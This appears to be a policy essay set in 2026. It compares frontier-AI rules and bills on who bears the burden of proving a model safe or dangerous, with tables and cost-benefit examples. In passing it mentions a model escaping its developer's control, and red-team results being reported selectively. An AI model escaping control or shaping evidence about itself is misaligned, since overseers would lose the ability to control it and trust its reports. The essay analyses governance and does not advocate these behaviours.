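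Bipartisan talks in the Senate had seemed the most likely route to a law in 2026, but Gold (2026) reported in September that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). They had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House "kill switch" bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published six principles (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*).

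The table compares the main rules and proposals. It includes two documents that are not bills. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) is a design for an approval system, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) is a proposal modeled on how the United States handles nuclear materials and dangerous germs.

| Rule or proposal | What the evidence must show | Who supplies it | How strong it must be | Who decides |
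|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Whether the model's hacking ability reaches a classified threshold | Government testers, if the developer gives them access | No stated level | The developer |
| SB 53 (California) | What the developer found when it assessed catastrophic risks | The developer | No stated level, but the law forbids false claims | The developer |
| EU code | Each serious risk is acceptable under the developer's own criteria | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Enough to leave a safety margin | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |
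| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | The model is safe enough to train, and later to deploy | The developer | The regulator sets the level | The regulator |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | The developer takes reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe | The developer, on request | "Reasonable" | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The model could cause a catastrophe | Outside evaluators, then the Commerce Department | Enough to persuade a judge | A federal judge |
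| *A Safety and Security Framework*, November 2026 | Safeguards match the model's hazard level | Federal examiners inside the company | The hazard scale sets the level | No stated power to block release |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer manages its risks as it has promised | The developer and independent auditors | No binding federal standard | The developer, unless the government steps in |
| MONITOR Act | The model qualifies for approval | The developer and independent verification organizations | The regulator sets the level | The regulator |
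| SAFE AI Act | The model meets government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The standards set the level | The commerce secretary |

### Voluntary tests and an informal veto

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 deals mainly with computer security. According to a summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, down from 90 days in an earlier version. The final order says it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

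The order attaches no consequence to the test result, so a developer could release a covered model as soon as the government finished testing it. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who was glad the process was voluntary but worried about the discretion it gave the director of the National Security Agency. Londoño thought the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

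Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, and hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

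OpenAI could legally have refused, but refusing would have been risky because the government had just forced a rival's models off the market. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls the two interventions a de facto licensing scheme. Companies had to wait for permission, as they would under a real licensing law, but they had no published criteria to prepare for and no clear way to appeal.

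In September the White House added a second order and an accord with the industry, which the vice president presented as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is nonbinding, but on 3 December officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

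### Disclosure and acceptable risk

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter rule, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no such prohibition. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessment of its catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about those risks. But a developer could truthfully report that its model is dangerous and release it the same day if its own framework allowed this.

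The EU code goes further by requiring developers to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. For each serious risk, they define tiers, based mostly on what a model can do, and explain which tiers are acceptable and why. They must leave a safety margin for weak tests, safeguards that may fail, and abilities that may emerge later. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead, or restrict or withhold the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this pattern, with tiers for hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

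Suppose a developer decides that a model may score up to 60% on a test of laboratory knowledge. Because it thinks better prompting could add ten points, it treats any score above 50% as unacceptable. The developer has chosen the test, the limit and the margin, so a careless company could follow every step and still accept a large risk. The evaluator METR (2025) similarly wrote that it did not believe its own example of such a framework, which draws mainly on the code, would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The main protection is the European Commission's power under the AI Act to demand changes and, if necessary, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

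Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would certify only that a large developer had complied with its chosen framework, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. A heater company that promised to test ten heaters and did so would pass such an audit, even though testing so few reveals almost nothing about the risk of fire. Only "very large" developers would have an independent verification organization judge whether their safety practices were adequate.

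These rules also have to define which developers they cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The July FRONTIER Act used the same computing threshold but defined a large developer by $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Anthropic's June framework would set the computing threshold at 10²⁵ operations and cover companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). Revenue thresholds exempt small companies, and a computing threshold can miss a dangerous model if someone trained it with little computing on a stronger model's outputs.

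Most of these proposals reserve their strongest powers for catastrophes. The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, which is nearly the same as SB 53's threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier federal draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The difference matters for fraud because if a model helped a thousand unconnected criminals steal $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

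### Who has to persuade whom

*Certified Safe* puts the burden of proof entirely on the developer, but only for the largest projects. A developer would need a regulator's approval before a large training run and again before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards. The first decision would come before the model existed, so most of the evidence for it would have to concern security, testing plans, and the behavior of earlier models. Salvador thinks one of the main difficulties is specifying what makes a model ready for deployment.

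Anthropic's position has changed several times in 2026. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the president's order should go further and require testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The framework Anthropic published at the same time would have developers show how they had reduced catastrophic risks and answer to an agency with the power to act on the results. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company was showing to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the procedure:

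1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, examine the developer and its frontier models.
2. If they find that a model could cause a catastrophe through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control, they tell the department within 72 hours of finishing.
3. The department presents the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who decides whether to stop the release.

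No other agency could suspend the model. The developer would have to submit to evaluation, while the burden of proving danger would fall on the government. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this arrangement after losing Fable for 19 days because of a letter. The idea still has merit, because a judge would have made the government show its evidence.

The level of proof could matter even more than who bears the burden. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. If the government had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it could not stop a model with a 40% chance of causing one. If it only had to show that the model could cause one, the result would depend on whether the judge considered the model with or without its safeguards. OpenAI believed that Astra could break into well-protected systems, so Astra without safeguards might well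 have failed this test. To block Astra as sold, with its safeguards, the government would have had to show that they were too weak.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed broader legislation in November, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower progress at the frontier. One idea is for developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Every developer would have to accept this known delay, and nobody would have to prove that the model was dangerous, which avoids the dispute over the burden of proof.

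The Senate draft focuses on the developer's conduct. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, an obligation lawyers call a duty of care. This is easier for a developer to show than that a model is harmless. But reasonable steps do not guarantee a safe model, especially if nobody knows which steps work. The draft would therefore also let the government block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in court.

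A deadline can implicitly shift the burden of proof. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, instead proposes a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore argues that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to evaluate models, and CAISI's staff is small.

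US drug law once had a similar default. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. If she had done nothing, the drug could have gone on sale. In 1962, Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval.

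Any new law would also need time to take effect. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would take 18 months. Britain is further behind. A parliamentary committee reported in November that the country had neither a requirement for safety evidence before release nor the power to halt a deployment (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

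### Evaluators inside the company

Most of these rules depend on evidence that developers produce about their own models. Brundage (2026) observes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. A company can mislead them without lying, by choosing which results to publish.

Suppose a dangerous model has a 70% chance of passing any one red-team campaign. If a developer reports three clean campaigns, a reader might calculate that a dangerous model would produce this result only 34% of the time (0.7³). But if the developer ran ten campaigns and reported only three clean ones, a dangerous model would produce enough clean campaigns for that report 99.8% of the time. The three results are then almost worthless as evidence, but a reader can't tell without knowing about the other seven campaigns.

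Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They can see failed tests and unfinished drafts, question the people who ran the tests, and ask for another test. METR found a mistake about training in Anthropic's first sabotage report by asking such questions. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions, which have already kept much of METR's most informative evidence from readers.

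Evaluators also need to be independent of the company they evaluate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

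Under the White House accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, much as the factories did before the experiment. Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not affect their independence, which would be hard to check. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators. The SAFE AI Act and *A Safety and Security Framework* would avoid this conflict of interest by using government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

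Government evaluators can also become too friendly with a company. Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked finance professor David Beim to review its bank supervision. His 2009 report found that staff were too deferential to the banks and afraid to speak up. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

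### Two ways to be wrong

Even an independent evaluator will often be unable to tell whether a model is safe. A regulator may then block a safe model or allow the release of a dangerous one. The first error is more likely if the developer bears the burden of proof, and the second is more likely if the government does.

Suppose developers propose 100 models, of which 96 are safe and four would each cause a disaster. Evaluators correctly clear 50 of the safe models and identify one of the dangerous ones. They can't decide about the other 49, of which 46 are safe and three are dangerous. Each safe model would provide $2 billion in public benefits. Blocking all 49 would lose $92 billion in benefits, while releasing them would cause three disasters.

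| Harm from each disaster | Cost of blocking the uncertain models | Cost of releasing them |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $92 billion | $3 billion |
| $10 billion | $92 billion | $30 billion |
| $100 billion | $92 billion | $300 billion |
| $1 trillion | $92 billion | $3 trillion |

The government should bear the burden of proof for disasters of $10 billion or less, and the developer should bear it for disasters of $100 billion or more. The burden should shift at about $31 billion (92/3), although the evidence about the models is the same throughout. By this reckoning, the $1 billion threshold in several of the proposals is far too low to justify blocking every model whose safety is uncertain. A pandemic would be far above $31 billion, since Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion.

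The level of proof should depend on the size of the harm too. If p is the chance that a particular model is dangerous, B the benefit if it is safe and H the harm if it isn't, releasing the model is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − p)B > pH, or p < B/(B + H)

If a model's release would bring a benefit of $2 billion and a possible harm of $10 billion, a regulator could accept up to a 17% chance that the model is dangerous. For the same benefit, the limit would be 0.2% if the possible harm were $1 trillion, and about one in 8,000 if it were $16 trillion. Current tests may not be able to provide enough confidence to meet the limit for the largest harms.

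The example treats blocking as permanent, although a blocked developer can usually run more tests and apply again. Suppose that developers who bear the burden of proof collect enough evidence to clear 40 of the 46 safe models, after a delay that loses a tenth of their benefits. The cost of blocking falls from $92 billion to $20 billion, of which $12 billion comes from the six models that never go on sale and $8 billion from the delays. The best rule then changes at about $7 billion instead of $31 billion. If the extra tests also wrongly cleared one of the dangerous models, it would change at $10 billion.

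Opponents of blocking often argue that a foreign company will soon release an equally dangerous model anyway. If so, blocking the American model prevents less harm, but it also deprives users of less, because they can get most of the benefits from the foreign model. The foreign model is a reason to allow release only if it would replace more of the harm than of the benefit. This is plausible if attackers will use any model they can find, while hospitals and banks are reluctant to use a foreign one.

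### The case against approval and the reply

Critics of approval before release doubt that a regulator could make these judgments well. In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, New and Castro (2018) of the think tank Center for Data Innovation opposed a single regulator for algorithms because no one agency could understand all the fields that use them. They compared it to having one agency regulate all human decisions. The objection is strong against an agency that would approve a chatbot for medicine, law and education together, but much weaker against the recent proposals, most of which concentrate on a few catastrophic risks.

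In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) of the American Enterprise Institute argues that ordinary risk management does not suit generative AI. This is a more difficult objection, and it resembles Carpenter and Ezell's doubt about unknown harms. It applies to the two-error calculation, since nobody knows how many of the next 100 models will be dangerous. But the uncertainty does not favor release, because someone who can't tell whether the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is 0.01% or 5% has good reason to want more evidence before taking the risk.

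Cato mainly worries that officials will abuse their discretion, and the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 gives it good reason to worry. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) also calls for one federal law to replace state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork would be costly and confusing. In September, a group of organizations instead asked the Senate for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would answer much of the complaint about discretion, but it would work more slowly than a letter from the commerce secretary.

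Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, has long argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI instead of restricting the technology. This works reasonably well for fraud, where the courts can punish the fraudster and make a careless company pay, but badly for catastrophes. A developer worth $500 billion could pay at most about 3% of the cost of a $16 trillion pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Victims might also be unable to prove that the model contributed.

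Drug regulation provides some evidence about how requiring approval affects the supply of new products. Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States fell from about 40 a year to 16 after Congress began requiring proof of benefit in 1962. The law was probably not the only cause, since the decline had started earlier and also occurred in other countries. But a rule that discouraged even a quarter of useful new models would do considerable harm. Large companies can also afford approval more easily than small ones, which is why David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

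The best reply to the critics is that much of the evidence will not exist unless somebody can refuse approval. The same 1962 law led the FDA to review drugs it had earlier approved for safety alone. By 1984 it had completed action on 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Companies had been selling these drugs for years without having to find out whether they worked. An AI developer similarly has little reason to run an expensive uplift trial when the government bears the burden of proof, because the results can only give the government a reason to block its model. When the developer bears the burden, the trial may be its only way to get the model approved.

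A regulator that can veto a release will not necessarily get good evidence, because developers will produce whatever the regulator accepts. If it accepts a high refusal rate on a public list of harmful requests, developers will train their models to refuse those requests, and the regulator will learn little about how the models respond to other harmful ones.
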